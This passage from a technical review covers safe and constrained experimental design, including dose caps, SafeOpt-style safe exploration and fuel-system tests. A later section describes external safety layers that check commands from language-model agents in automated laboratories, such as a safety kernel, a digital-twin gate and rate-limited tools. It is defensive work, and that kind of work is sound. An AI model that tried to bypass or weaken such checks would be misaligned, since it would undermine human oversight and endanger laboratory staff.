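Limits can reduce the information from an experiment by surprisingly little. Filová, Somogyi and Harman (2025), in *Optimal Exact Designs of Multiresponse Experiments under Linear and Sparsity Constraints*, planned a hypothetical trial with 100 patients and whole-number doses from 0 to 100. A patient counts as a failure if the drug has no effect or causes a toxic reaction. They began with the D-optimal plan and added one limit after another. In the table, a D-efficiency of 98% means that 98 patients under the original plan would give the same precision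 as 100 under the new one. The last column follows from their model of toxicity.

| Limit added | D-efficiency | Expected failures | Cost | Patients on the top dose, and their risk of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 49 | 712 | 23 patients, 81% |
| At most 40 expected failures | 98% | 40 | 598 | 19 patients, 76% |
| Cost of at most 500 | 96% | 40 | 499 | 16 patients, 72% |
| At least six different doses | 95% | 40 | 500 | 15 patients, 72% |
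| Doses at least 10 apart | 94% | 39 | 500 | 16 patients, 72% |
| 10 to 25 patients on each dose used | 89% | 37 | 500 | 14 patients, 69% |

Safety limits need not ruin an experiment. The first limit prevents about a fifth of the failures and reduces efficiency by only 2%. With all the limits in force, the trial costs 30% less and has a quarter fewer failures, and about 12 extra patients would restore the original precision.

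But the highest dose hardly changes. Under the most restricted plan, 14 patients still receive a dose that harms about 69% of those who take it, because every limit on harm or cost in the table applies to a total. A 20% limit on each patient's risk would rule out every dose above 67. Filová and colleagues point out that removing options from a finite list poses no major computational problem, so such a limit is easy to impose.

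The limit of 40 also applies to a predicted number of failures, calculated from guessed values of the model's parameters. If toxicity began about eight units lower on the dose scale than guessed, the second plan in the table would produce about 47 failures, even though its predicted number would still be within the limit.

### Planning around a limit that changes

When each result guides the next trial, the experimenter has to keep track of the limits, because each choice can restrict later ones. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner called COPEx that does this. It records the data so far, D, and a *constraint state*, z, which can include the previous setting, the condition of the equipment or the remaining budget. The constraint state determines the *admissible set*, X(z), which is the set of designs the experimenter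 may choose next.

A step-size constraint admits only designs close to the last one:

|x_t − x_{t−1}| ≤ δ

A limit of δ on how much the setting x may change between consecutive experiments suits a sensor that a robot has to carry from place to place, or a furnace that cracks if it heats up too fast. The limit doesn't restrict where x ends up. With δ = 1, an experimenter can go from x = 1 to x = 100 in 99 steps, and the protection comes from being able to notice trouble on the way.

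Under a budget constraint, a design x can be tried only if its cost c(x) is below the remaining budget b. After the trial, the remaining budget becomes b − c(x). This requires knowing the cost of each design before running it.

The aim is to gain as much information as possible over the whole series. If V_t(D, z) is the most information that an experimenter can expect from trial t onward, then

V_t(D, z) = max over x in X(z) of { EIG(x; D) + γ · E[ V_{t+1}(D′, z′) ] }

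This is a *Bellman recursion*. The first term is the expected information gain of the next trial. The second is the average value of the situation that follows, with data D′ and constraint state z′. The factor γ is at most 1 and gives later trials less weight. A design that yields a lot of information but uses up the budget scores well on the first term and badly on the second.

The third row of the straight-line table shows the effect of the second term. Suppose each trial costs x⁴ and the budget is 81. A planner that considers only the next trial spends the whole budget on one trial at x = 3 and gains 1.15 nats. A planner that looks one trial further ahead splits the budget between two trials at about x = 2.5 and gains 1.31 nats. When cost rises this steeply with x, looking ahead makes each trial milder and the series more informative. If the cost were x, looking ahead would still favor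 a single harsh trial.

Solving the recursion exactly is infeasible for most problems, because every possible result leads to another choice. COPEx therefore works with a small tree of imagined outcomes. For a candidate design, it draws one or two plausible results from the model, updates the beliefs as though each had happened, and picks a next design on each branch. It adjusts all the designs in the tree together, subject to the limits at every point, and the experimenter runs only the first one. After the real result comes in, COPEx builds a new tree. Two neural networks, trained beforehand on simulated experiments, make this fast enough to be practical. One updates the beliefs, and the other suggests starting designs for the search.

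### Deleting forbidden designs after training

A simpler way to impose a limit is *masking*. An experimenter takes a network that learned to choose designs without any limit and deletes the forbidden designs from its list each time it chooses, so the network cannot pick them.

Applying a limit to a network that was trained without one wastes information. The network learned which early experiments are useful when every later experiment is available, so it may choose one whose value depends on a follow-up that the limit forbids. The experiments it does run also soon produce histories unlike any in its training, where its choices are less reliable.

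Guo and colleagues tested COPEx on locating a signal source in a unit square with 30 measurements. The sensor could move at most 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 between measurements. They compared COPEx with ALINE, which they regard as the best existing trained network, and masked the moves ALINE was forbidden to make. COPEx gained more information at all three limits, and the gap was widest at the tightest limit.

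The budget experiment comes from behavioral economics. To infer a participant's preferences, the experimenter asks them to compare two baskets of goods and rate how much better one is than the other. Abrupt changes between questions can confuse people, so the budget limits the total change in the quantities of goods over the series of questions. The table gives the average information gained before the budget ran out, over 100 runs.

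| Method | Nats, budget 100 | Nats, budget 150 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPEx, no lookahead | 5.26 | 6.12 | 10 |
| COPEx, one step ahead | 7.03 | 7.47 | 19 |
| COPEx, three steps ahead | 6.36 | 6.94 | 29 |
| ALINE | 4.46 | 5.70 | 0.07 |
| RL-BOED, an older trained network | 4.93 | 4.98 | 0.002 |
| VPCE, which optimizes one trial at a time | 2.18 | 2.54 | 106 |

Looking one step ahead with a budget of 100 gave better results than not looking ahead with a budget of 150. Better planning can therefore substitute for a larger budget.

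The drop at three steps is harder to interpret. Part of it may be chance, because the 95% confidence intervals for one and three steps overlap, but it appears at both budgets. Guo and colleagues suggest that errors in the network that updates the beliefs build up with each imagined result. On the source-location problem, their statistic for the gap between the network's beliefs and a more exact calculation rose steadily from 0.42 at the start of the tree to 0.64 five steps down. A long plan can therefore stay within every limit and still choose poor experiments, because its later steps rely on less accurate beliefs.

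### A hazard with a price

One of the COPEx tests sounds like a test of forbidden regions. In the "Hazard Center" task, the experimenter maps an unknown function over a square that runs from −5 to 5 in each direction, with a hazard in the middle. A measurement at distance r from the center costs

c = 0.05 + exp(−r² / 4.5)

which is 1.05 at the center and close to 0.05 near the edges. Each measurement must also lie within 1 unit of the last one in both directions. COPEx then maximizes the predicted information divided by 1 plus the predicted cost, with later steps counting for less.

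The step size is a hard limit, but the hazard is only a cost in a ratio, as in the previous section. For a single measurement, the divisor is 2.05 at the center and 1.05 near the edges, so a measurement at the center is chosen if it's about twice as informative. In an example run from Guo and colleagues, COPEx explored the low-cost outskirts first and entered the hazard once little was left to learn outside it. For the same total cost, it mapped the function more accurately than the simpler methods they compared. This is a sensible way to save money, but it would only delay a robot's entry into a fire, not prevent it.

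In a second version of the task, the series ended when the total cost reached a fixed budget. A budget of 2 allowed roughly ten measurements and a budget of 4 roughly twenty, but neither ruled out a measurement at the exact center. With the smaller budget, looking three steps ahead gave the most accurate map. With the larger one, looking ahead made little difference, because the budget doesn't affect a three-step plan until it is nearly used up.

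The mathematics of COPEx would allow a true forbidden region, because an experimenter could leave the center out of the admissible set. The experimenter would need to know where the hazard is, but the formula for c already assumes this.

### Doses capped at the maximum tolerated dose

Early clinical trials do use forbidden regions. Sverdlov and colleagues model each patient as having one of three outcomes: no effect, benefit without toxicity, or toxicity. They look for the D-optimal plan among those that never exceed the *maximum tolerated dose*, defined as the dose with a 20% probability of toxicity. Some of their plans also exclude doses below the *minimum effective dose*, at which 20% of patients would see no effect.

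A capped D-optimal plan can yield much more information than a best intention design. One such design raises the dose after a patient shows no effect, repeats it after a success and lowers it after a toxic reaction, without going above the estimated cap. In scenario A, this rule achieves 98% of the success rate that patients would have if everyone got the best dose, but its D-efficiency is only 42%. The capped D-optimal plan achieves 85% of that success rate. In scenario B, where a wide range of doses is both safe and effective, the simple rule's D-efficiency falls to 2%.

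The next table covers scenario A, where the cap is 80 mg, and scenario C, where the drug is very safe over the original range of doses. The number of toxic reactions follows from the model.

| Plan | Highest dose used | Risk of toxicity there | Share of patients there | Toxic reactions per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, capped | 80 mg | 20% | 36% | 8 |
| A, capped, with a minimum dose | 80 mg | 20% | 47% | 10 |
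| C, original range | 320 mg | 0.4% | 35% | 0.2 |
| C, wider range | 963 mg | 20% | 32% | 7 |

In scenario A the cap holds, since no patient receives more than 80 mg, but 36% receive exactly 80 mg. The D-optimal plan still favors high doses, so it uses the highest one available, just as the best x in the straight-line example is at the end of the dial. The choice of 20% therefore determines how much risk that 36% of patients face.

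Adding the minimum effective dose as a lower limit raises the share of patients at the cap to 47%. This limit is meant to spare patients useless doses, but those doses were also the least toxic, and the plan had put 28% of patients on the lowest one. Without them, D-efficiency falls to 74%, so about 135 patients are needed to match the precision of 100. The larger trial would have about 14 toxic reactions, compared with 8 in the original, so two limits that each protect patients can work against each other.

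In scenario C the original range stops at 320 mg, where toxicity is so rare that the trial provides almost no information about it. The maximum tolerated dose is about three times higher. When Sverdlov and colleagues extend the range to about 1,000 mg, D-efficiency rises by a factor of 5.7, or 5.4 if doses must come from a fixed list. About 18 patients would then give as much precision as 100 did before. For estimating the best dose alone, the gain is 44-fold, or 28-fold with the fixed list.

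Widening the range was reasonable here, because the old limit was much stricter than the 20% standard required. The expected number of toxic reactions in a trial of equal precision rises from about 0.2 to about 1.3, which many trial teams would accept in order to enroll 82 fewer people. Still, a fivefold gain from changing one number is a strong incentive to change it, whether or not the old number was too cautious. A hard limit stops the algorithm from choosing a forbidden experiment, but the people who run the trial can still look at the efficiency figures and ask for a higher limit.

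When doses come from a fixed list, a cap described as 20% can permit a higher risk, because Sverdlov and colleagues define the maximum tolerated dose as the one whose risk is closest to 20%. On the longer list in scenario C, that dose has a risk of 22.6%. In scenario A, when the list is cut from nine doses to five, the highest permitted dose has a risk of only 11%, and D-efficiency drops to 78%.

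A larger difficulty is that nobody knows the maximum tolerated dose when the trial begins. In the model, the logarithm of this dose is

(ln(0.2 / 0.8) − θ₃) / θ₄

where θ₃ and θ₄ describe how toxicity rises with the logarithm of the dose. These are two of the four parameters that the trial is meant to estimate. Qiu and Wong (2023), in *Nature-inspired Metaheuristics for finding Optimal Designs for the Continuation-Ratio Models*, note that the guesses behind a local design can come from a pilot study or a similar drug. When the same guesses also fix the cap, a poor one can make the design dangerous as well as inefficient. If the drug in scenario A were twice as potent as the team believed, with toxicity setting in at half the expected dose, the 80 mg cap would carry a risk of 33%, and 36% of the patients would be taking it.

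Sverdlov and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons assume the true parameter values are known. They propose starting with a simple rule, like the one that moves the dose up or down after each patient, and switching to the capped plan once there is enough data to estimate the curve. The cap would then change as results came in, and the first patients would take their doses before anyone could estimate the cap well.

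## Learning where the danger lies while experimenting

An experimenter can also plan from the start to revise the safety limit during the experiment. The first trial uses a setting known to be harmless, and the experimenter measures how close each trial comes to danger. Those readings show which nearby settings are safe enough to try next. The experimenter doesn't need to know beforehand where the danger begins, and if all goes well, no trial crosses into it.

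*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) motivates this approach with therapy for spinal cord injuries. Doctors can stimulate the spinal cord with many patterns of electrodes, but they can't tell in advance which ones will be painful or harmful. Because similar patterns tend to have similar effects, a doctor can start with a safe pattern, try similar ones and work outward. Each trial corrects the estimate of where the limit lies, whereas a dose cap calculated from a bad guess stays wrong until someone recalculates it.

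### SafeOpt step by step

SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui and colleagues propose, is a form of Bayesian optimization. The experimenter can measure a quantity f(x) at each design x, and a design is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. The original version also tries to maximize f, such as the response of a leg muscle. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) introduces a successor, StageOpt, which models safety and performance as separate functions.

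SafeOpt represents f with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) at every untried design. The model assumes that nearby designs have similar values, and a formula called the *kernel* sets how fast the similarity decreases with distance. The algorithm works as follows.

1. The experimenter supplies at least one starting design known to be safe.
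2. After each trial, the model gives every design a lower bound, μ(x) − bσ(x), and an upper bound, μ(x) + bσ(x). The number b sets how cautious the bounds are.
3. SafeOpt adds a design x′ to the *safe set* if some design x already in the set has a lower bound of at least h + L·|x − x′|. Here L is the *Lipschitz constant*, the steepest slope that f can have.
4. Within the safe set, it marks the *expanders*, whose results could be good enough to certify a new design, and the *maximizers*, which could turn out to be the best design.
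5. It runs the expander or maximizer with the widest gap between its bounds, and returns to step 2.

SafeOpt never runs a design outside the safe set, however informative it would be. The expanders matter because a search for good results alone can stall. Sui and colleagues tested a simpler rule that always ran the safe design with the highest upper bound. On 100 random functions, it did worse on average than SafeOpt because it sometimes failed to test poor designs at the edge of the safe set that had better designs beyond them.

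### A vessel under pressure

Suppose an experimenter can heat a vessel to any setting x from 0 to 10. Let f(x) be the margin, in bar, between the pressure inside and the highest pressure the vessel can withstand. A setting is safe if this margin is at least h = 0. The true margin is 6 − x, so settings above 6 are dangerous, but the experimenter knows only that x = 0 is safe and that the margin changes by at most L = 2 bar per unit of x. Suppose also that a few repeated measurements at any setting give a lower bound 0.2 bar below the true margin.

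At x = 0, the lower bound on the margin is 5.8 bar. Even if the margin shrank at the steepest possible rate, 2 bar per unit, it would reach zero only after 5.8 / 2 = 2.9 units, so every setting up to 2.9 is safe. The experimenter tries 2.9 next and repeats the process.

| Setting tried | True margin (bar) | Lower bound (bar) | Safe set now reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 5.80 | 2.90 |
| 2.90 | 3.10 | 2.90 | 4.35 |
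| 4.35 | 1.65 | 1.45 | 5.08 |
| 5.08 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 5.44 |
| 5.44 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 5.62 |

Each round covers half the remaining distance to 5.8, and no trial crosses the limit. The settings between 5.8 and 6 are safe, but the experiment never tries them because the margin there is smaller than the measurement error.

The result depends heavily on L. With L = 4, five rounds reach only 4.42. With L = 0.5, the reading at x = 0 is enough to certify the whole range as safe, including x = 10, where the pressure is actually 4 bar over the limit. The experimenter has to guess how suddenly the margin can shrink instead of guessing the highest safe setting.

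### What the guarantee covers

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in the series is safe and SafeOpt eventually finds a design within ε of the best one it can reach. The proof requires that the starting designs really are safe, that f never changes faster than L, that the noise is bounded and averages zero, and that f is no rougher than a bound B allows. (Whether anyone can check these conditions on real equipment is a separate question.)

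It also requires very cautious bounds. At trial t, the number of standard deviations is

b = √(2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ))

where γ is the most information that t trials could give about f. At the tenth trial, with δ = 5%, γ = 1 and B left out altogether, b is about 211. Narrowing f down to within one standard deviation of the noise would then take tens of thousands of repeats. People who use these methods usually set b to a small constant instead, and the proof no longer covers what they do.

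In tests, the method was still far safer than an unrestricted search. Sui and colleagues used recorded data from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, and counted a stimulation as unsafe if the muscle response fell below a threshold. A standard algorithm with no safety rule soon chose unsafe stimulations. SafeOpt rarely did, and it still covered a large part of the reachable patterns. It behaved similarly when recommending films, with the average rating as the threshold. These tests replayed existing data, so unsafe choices caused no harm. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies the same steps to the settings of a drone's flight controller, with a minimum level of performance as the threshold.

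### Aiming the information at safety

SafeOpt prefers uncertain designs, but an uncertain result is not always one that reveals much about what else is safe. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, therefore go back to the expected information gain. As in the example of the sensor and the drifting substance, the choice of θ decides which experiment is best. In their method, ISE, θ is the answer to a yes-or-no question about another design, z: is z safe? The score of running x is

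I(x, z) = H(is z safe?) − E[ H(is z safe? | y, x) ]

where y is the outcome at x. ISE considers every x in the safe set together with every z, safe or not, and runs the x from the highest-scoring pair.

The uncertainty in a yes-or-no answer is greatest when the odds are even, at ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If z has a 1% chance of being unsafe, only 0.06 nats remain to be learned about its safety. In the straight-line experiment, a larger x always brought more information. Here no trial can score above 0.69 nats, however extreme it is, and a trial scores well only if it helps to locate the danger. The strongest argument for the approach is that the objective that favored drastic experiments helps to avoid them when the question is whether a point is safe.

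ISE still begins by running designs at the boundary of the safe set, much as the capped dose-finding plans put many patients at the cap, because a safe design usually provides the most information about a doubtful one when the two are close together. Bottero and colleagues set b = 2 in their experiments. A design exactly on the boundary then has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe if the model is right, and this risk accumulates over a long series of experiments.

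ISE counts a design as safe if μ(x) − bσ(x) ≥ 0, without using the Lipschitz constant, so the kernel alone determines how far the safe set extends from each reading. Suppose the model starts with a prediction of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, and a noise-free reading at x = 0 gives a margin of 2. With b = 2 and the usual bell-shaped kernel, the safe set then extends 0.83 *length scales* in each direction, where the length scale is the distance over which the kernel treats values as similar. Doubling the assumed length scale doubles the region counted as safe from this one reading. Bottero and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of kernel becomes even more important when safety is at stake.

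ISE was first compared with StageOpt's method of expanding the safe set on 100 random functions of two variables, with 100 trials each. ISE certified at least as much of the space as StageOpt did with any Lipschitz constant tried, and about as much as a variant of StageOpt that, like ISE, doesn't need the constant. On a curve that falls steeply and then levels off just above the threshold, StageOpt did badly when the constant was too low, because it spent trials deep in safe territory, and it ran out of expanders when the constant was too high.

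Trials on the random functions were unsafe only 0.01% to 0.05% of the time with every method, but these functions came from the same Gaussian process that the algorithms used as their model. In a simulation of a pole balancing on a cart, where a trial was unsafe if the pole tilted too far, 5.5% of ISE's trials and 5.0% of StageOpt's were unsafe. Both rates are more than twice 2.3%, the highest probability of being unsafe that a permitted design can have under the model, so the model was probably overconfident about the pole.

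### Looking for the best design as well

ISE maps the safe region but doesn't search it for the best design. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) adds that search with a method called ISE-BO. For each safe design, ISE-BO calculates two information gains, one about the safety of another design and one about the highest value available within the safe set. It then runs the design with the largest gain of either kind. Both gains are in nats, so they can be compared without choosing a penalty weight, although Bottero and colleagues note that the comparison works best when safety and performance have similar scales.

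Both parts are necessary because a search for the best value alone can neglect unpromising edges of the safe set, as the simpler rule tested against SafeOpt did. Bottero and colleagues prove that, with a finite list of designs, ISE-BO eventually certifies every design that can be reached safely and finds the best of them. This guarantee again holds with high probability, and only if the model's assumptions are correct.

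ISE-BO did about as well as SafeOpt on 50 random test problems with 100 trials each and in a simulation of a rotating pendulum. It did better in harder cases. In one, the best design lay beyond a long stretch that was barely safe, and SafeOpt crossed it efficiently only with a well-chosen Lipschitz constant. In another, the measurements were noisier in one half of the space than in the other. ISE-BO accounts for noise when it estimates how informative a trial will be, while SafeOpt sampled both halves about equally often and progressed more slowly.

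An unrestricted search broke the safety limit hundreds of times as often as ISE-BO and SafeOpt did. The paper's table gives violation rates of 0.379 for the unrestricted search and 0.001 for each of the other two. It labels these figures as percentages, but they are more likely fractions, because an unrestricted search on such functions should break the limit far more often than once in 260 trials.

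### Mapping a whole response

A search for the best design can stop once it finds one, but engineers often want a model of everything a machine does within its limits, which requires information about that whole range. *Safe active learning* runs the most informative trial among those the model predicts are safe enough. In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter and colleagues (2015) use one Gaussian process to separate safe regions from unsafe ones and choose trials by their entropy. They derive an upper bound on the probability of failure and test the method on the task of holding up a simulated pendulum.

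Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, a corrected version of a 2018 paper, extend the method to machines whose response depends on what happened a moment earlier. Each trial is a short ramp from the current settings to new ones. One Gaussian process predicts the machine's response along the ramp and another predicts a safety value, which is zero at the limit and positive below it. The algorithm picks the ramp that maximizes the determinant of the response's predicted covariance matrix, a criterion closely related to information gain. The ramp must also satisfy

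probability that every point on the ramp is safe > 1 − α

Zimmer and colleagues set α = δ/N to keep the chance of any failure in N ramps below δ. For a 5% chance over 250 ramps, α is 0.0002. They also point out that demanding complete certainty would stop the algorithm from ever leaving its starting region.

They tried this on a high-pressure fuel injection system, where some combinations of engine speed and pump setting can raise the pressure enough to damage the equipment. After 25 ramps around a point that an expert considered safe, the algorithm planned 250 more. The α in this test was at least 0.5, thousands of times the value that their own rule gives for a 5% chance of failure. The algorithm could therefore choose a ramp that was as likely as not to exceed the limit. This was tolerable because the system interrupted any ramp that exceeded the maximum pressure.

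### Trials on a car engine

*Safe and Dynamic Design of Experiments* (Schillinger, 2019) reports how many trials broke the limit on a similar system, the fuel supply of a car's gasoline engine. The algorithm varied the engine speed and the pump setting, and each trial had to have a predicted 99% chance of keeping fuel pressure below 25 MPa. Schillinger compared it with an older method that starts with 25 evenly spread points and works through them from the safest outward. Once a point has broken the limit, the method skips later points that look unsafe.

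| | Planned points | Safe active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Points measured | 22 | 25 |
| Points over the limit | 3 | 0 |
| Error of the pressure model | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Safe test points recognized as safe | at least 99% | up to 95% |

Safe active learning did not break the limit in either 3 trials or 1, but its final model error was about a quarter larger, despite three more measurements. It also left some safe settings unexplored. For an engine, these are modest drawbacks. The evidence is limited, however, because Schillinger ran the safe method only twice, with an average of 0.5 violations. The engine also had a relief valve to cap the pressure if a trial went wrong.

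Schillinger then used safe active learning and a safe form of Bayesian optimization to tune the controller that regulates the fuel pressure. Each method ran 50 trials, of which 2 or 3 were unsafe. All of the unsafe trials were close to the boundary, so Schillinger did not consider them very critical.

Before the engine tests, Schillinger used simulations to compare two ways of learning the model's kernel. In some runs, the algorithm fitted the kernel to a batch of starting points from a small area known to be safe, then left it fixed. In others, it started without that batch and re-estimated the kernel as it went. Every run had 25 points in total, and the table gives averages over ten runs.

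| Starting points | Unsafe trials | Error of the pressure model | Safe test points recognized as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.7 | 4.51% | 78% |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.29% | 99% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1.03% | 98% |
| None, kernel re-estimated | 0.8 | 0.30% | 99% |

With five starting points, the algorithm chose 20 trials, and nearly three-quarters were unsafe, although each had a predicted 99% chance of being safe. Five readings from a small area were too few to show how quickly the pressure could change elsewhere. With 20 starting points, almost nothing went wrong, but only five trials were left for exploring, and the model's error was more than three times as large as with 12 starting points.

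Schillinger used the version that re-estimates the kernel on the engine, which removed the need to choose a batch size. For the first five points, Schillinger fixed the length scale of the safety model at a quarter of the range of each setting, then relaxed this limit in stages until the twentieth point. The safety of the early trials therefore depended on this rule of thumb, because the algorithm did not yet have enough data to improve on it.

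### Safe designs that stay out of reach

Some designs are safe but can't be certified as safe from the starting point. Methane mixed with air, for example, can burn at concentrations between roughly 5% and 15%. Below that range there is too little fuel, and above it too little oxygen. An algorithm that starts at 1% methane can work its way up toward 5%, but it can't get to 20%, even though that mixture wouldn't ignite.

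This follows from SafeOpt's test. Suppose a reading at x could certify a design x′ on the far side of an unsafe stretch. Every design in between is closer to x, so the same reading would certify them too, including the unsafe ones. That cannot happen if the lower bound and L are correct. An unsafe stretch therefore blocks the way completely when there is only one setting to vary, though with two or more there may be a safe way around it.

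For this reason Sui and colleagues promise only the best design reachable from the start, which may not be the best overall. In their tests and those of Bottero and colleagues, unrestricted searches sometimes found better designs than any the safe methods could reach. An additional starting point on the other side would solve the problem, but someone would have to know from another source that it was safe.

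*GoSafe* (2021) presents an algorithm that lets robots find safe settings separated from the known safe region by unsafe ones. The algorithm also learns the situations from which a backup controller can bring the robot back to safety, so it can try settings outside the known safe region and switch to the backup if a failure seems likely. The paper gives conditions under which this finds the best settings overall and reports tests on hardware. The method works only if there is time to intervene, as there may be when a robot starts to lose its balance but not when a gas mixture ignites.

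## Safeguards outside the algorithm that chooses experiments

In both fuel-system tests, the last safeguard was separate from the algorithm that chose the trials. Zimmer and colleagues' equipment interrupted any ramp that exceeded the maximum pressure, and Schillinger's engine had a relief valve. Some engineers want to build whole laboratories this way, with one algorithm searching for useful experiments and a separate layer checking every command before it reaches a pump or heater.

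The Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, lets agents built on language models operate some of its instruments. Drawing on that experience, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) advises, "Do not rely on the agent to enforce physical safety boundaries." If the firmware or control library doesn't already enforce a limit, developers should build it into the agent's tools. For example, an agent that needs an image should get one tool that takes an image at a given place, not separate control of the motors, shutter and detector. The agent should be able to issue only approved kinds of command, at a limited rate, and an operator should be able to override it at any moment.

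The rule works equally well for an algorithm that maximizes expected information gain, because a hard limit does not depend on how informative a trial would be. A relief valve, for example, opens at the same pressure in every trial.

### Limits on the state of the laboratory

*Safe-SDL* (2026) develops this view into a full design for self-driving laboratories. It is motivated by the risk that a language model can write a command that is valid code but chemically dangerous, and it cites tests in which such models often failed to recognize laboratory hazards. The design has three levels. A planner proposes experiments, a small trusted program called the *safety kernel* decides whether each step may go ahead, and controllers next to the hardware block anything that exceeds their own limits.

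The kernel works from an *operational design domain*, a term from the standard that defines levels of driving automation. For a car, the domain might be dry motorways in daylight. For a laboratory, it is a list of constraints on the state s, which includes temperatures, pressures, the positions of robot arms and the whereabouts of chemicals:

c_i(s) ≤ 0 for every constraint i

A temperature limit of 80 °C, for instance, becomes c(s) = T − 80. Other constraints can keep incompatible chemicals apart, keep a robot arm out of certain areas or fix the order of steps.

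These constraints apply to what the laboratory is doing at each moment, whereas the hard limits in dose-finding trials applied to designs. A moderate heater setting may look harmless in a list of designs but still overheat a vessel if it stays on long enough.

### A heating command that goes too far

Checking that the temperature is below 80 °C right now isn't enough, because a vessel at 79 °C may be heating too fast to stop in time. *Safe-SDL* therefore uses *control barrier functions*, a tool from control theory. The designer picks a function h(s) that is positive inside the limits and zero at the edge, and then requires

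dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The closer the state is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. A state that starts inside the limits then stays inside them, provided that the model of the equipment is right and the controls are strong enough. Whenever the planner's command would break this condition, the controller replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies it.

Suppose a vessel stands in a room at 20 °C, and its temperature T changes by

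dT/dt = u − 0.05(T − 20)

degrees per minute. Here u is the heating and the other term is the heat lost to the room. The planner commands u = 5. Left alone, the vessel would pass 80 °C after about 18 minutes and level off at 120 °C. With h = 80 − T and γ = 0.1, the condition becomes

u ≤ 0.05(T − 20) + 0.1(80 − T)

| Temperature (°C) | Highest heating allowed (°C per minute) | Heating applied | Resulting rise (°C per minute) |
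|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 60 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 70 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 80 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The controller leaves the command unchanged up to 40 °C, then reduces the heating just enough that the temperature gradually approaches 80 °C without ever crossing it. With γ = 0.5, it would not intervene until about 76 °C and would then have to cut the heating much more abruptly.

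The method's main attraction is that the smallest correction preserves as much of the planned experiment as possible, but it also leaves the vessel as close to the limit as the rules permit. Safety therefore depends heavily on the choice of 80 °C and on the model. If a reaction in the vessel adds 2 °C per minute that the equation leaves out, the same formula lets the temperature pass 80 °C and settle at 100 °C, whereas switching the heater off would have brought it down to 60 °C.

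A safety correction can also distort what the algorithm learns. In the straight-line experiment, suppose the algorithm requests x = 10 and a safety layer cuts it to 3 without reporting the change. If the algorithm analyses the result as though x were 10, it will estimate θ at about 30% of its true value, with a standard deviation of only 0.10. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, recommend separately recording the commanded conditions, those that occurred and those that the instruments observed. If the algorithm uses the true setting, the trial provides less information than planned but no longer distorts the estimate.

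### Simulating a step before running it

Barrier functions act while an experiment is running. *Safe-SDL* adds a protocol for checks before it starts, modeled on database transactions, in which a change either goes through completely or is abandoned. The planner first files a request. The system then reserves the equipment, so that no other process can interfere, and records its current state. Next it simulates the whole step in a *digital twin*, a software copy of the laboratory updated with sensor readings, and tests the simulated path against every constraint, including at moments between the start and the finish. The system sends the commands to the hardware only after these tests pass, and sensors then confirm the result. If the step fails a test, the system cancels it and logs the reason.

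The paper's main example is a planner that proposes adding all of a catalyst at once to finish a reaction quickly. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, more than the reactor can handle, so the safety kernel rejects the command and suggests slower addition. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the kernel accepts. The approach works well here because an informative experiment still takes place in a milder form.

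*Safe-SDL* presents the catalyst case as a documented intervention on UniLabOS, an operating system for automated laboratories, but doesn't name the reaction. The guarantee for barrier functions relies on existing mathematics. The complete framework is still a proposal, and the paper defers empirical deployment results to future versions.

A Google team has tested one part, the simulation gate, on real equipment. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, which draws on *Safe-SDL* and simulates each block of commands before a robot runs it. At one point an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulator rejected the move because the tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, and the agent switched to seven tips.

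The gate missed a subtler problem in the same experiment. Mixing had coated the inside of those seven tips with dye, which later washed off and added about 41% to the small amounts they delivered. VERID's simulator tracks volumes, shapes, tips and time, but it did not model liquid clinging to plastic. In this case, the result was some bad data. VERID also has rules against dangerous combinations of chemicals, but all three case studies used only food coloring and water, so they didn't test those rules.

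### The comparison with self-driving cars

*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares the development of these laboratories to that of other autonomous technologies, such as cars that can now navigate complex surroundings without human help. Laboratories are also becoming more autonomous, and as they take on a wider range of chemical processes, possible accidents extend from near misses to catastrophic failures. The paper therefore argues that safety should be at the forefront of research on these laboratories. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* likewise calls for assessing their risks before they come into wider use.

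The field has also copied the car industry's levels of automation. *Data‐Driven Materials Science for Energy‐Sustainable Applications* reports that researchers regard level 5, full automation, as out of reach for now and tend to prefer level 4 with a person in the loop. *Safe-SDL* has a similar scale from 0 to 5. A laboratory must typically complete hundreds of operations without an incident to move up from level 2, where people monitor it continuously, to level 3, where they stand by. It moves down automatically after an incident.

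This is a sensible way to earn trust, but a few hundred operations provide little evidence about rare accidents. After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the accident rate is still about 1% per run. The calculation also assumes that the next run resembles the previous ones, which is often reasonable for a car on a familiar road. An algorithm that picks experiments for their information tends to choose runs it can't yet predict, so its clean record is weaker evidence that the next run will be safe.

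### A camera that watches the room

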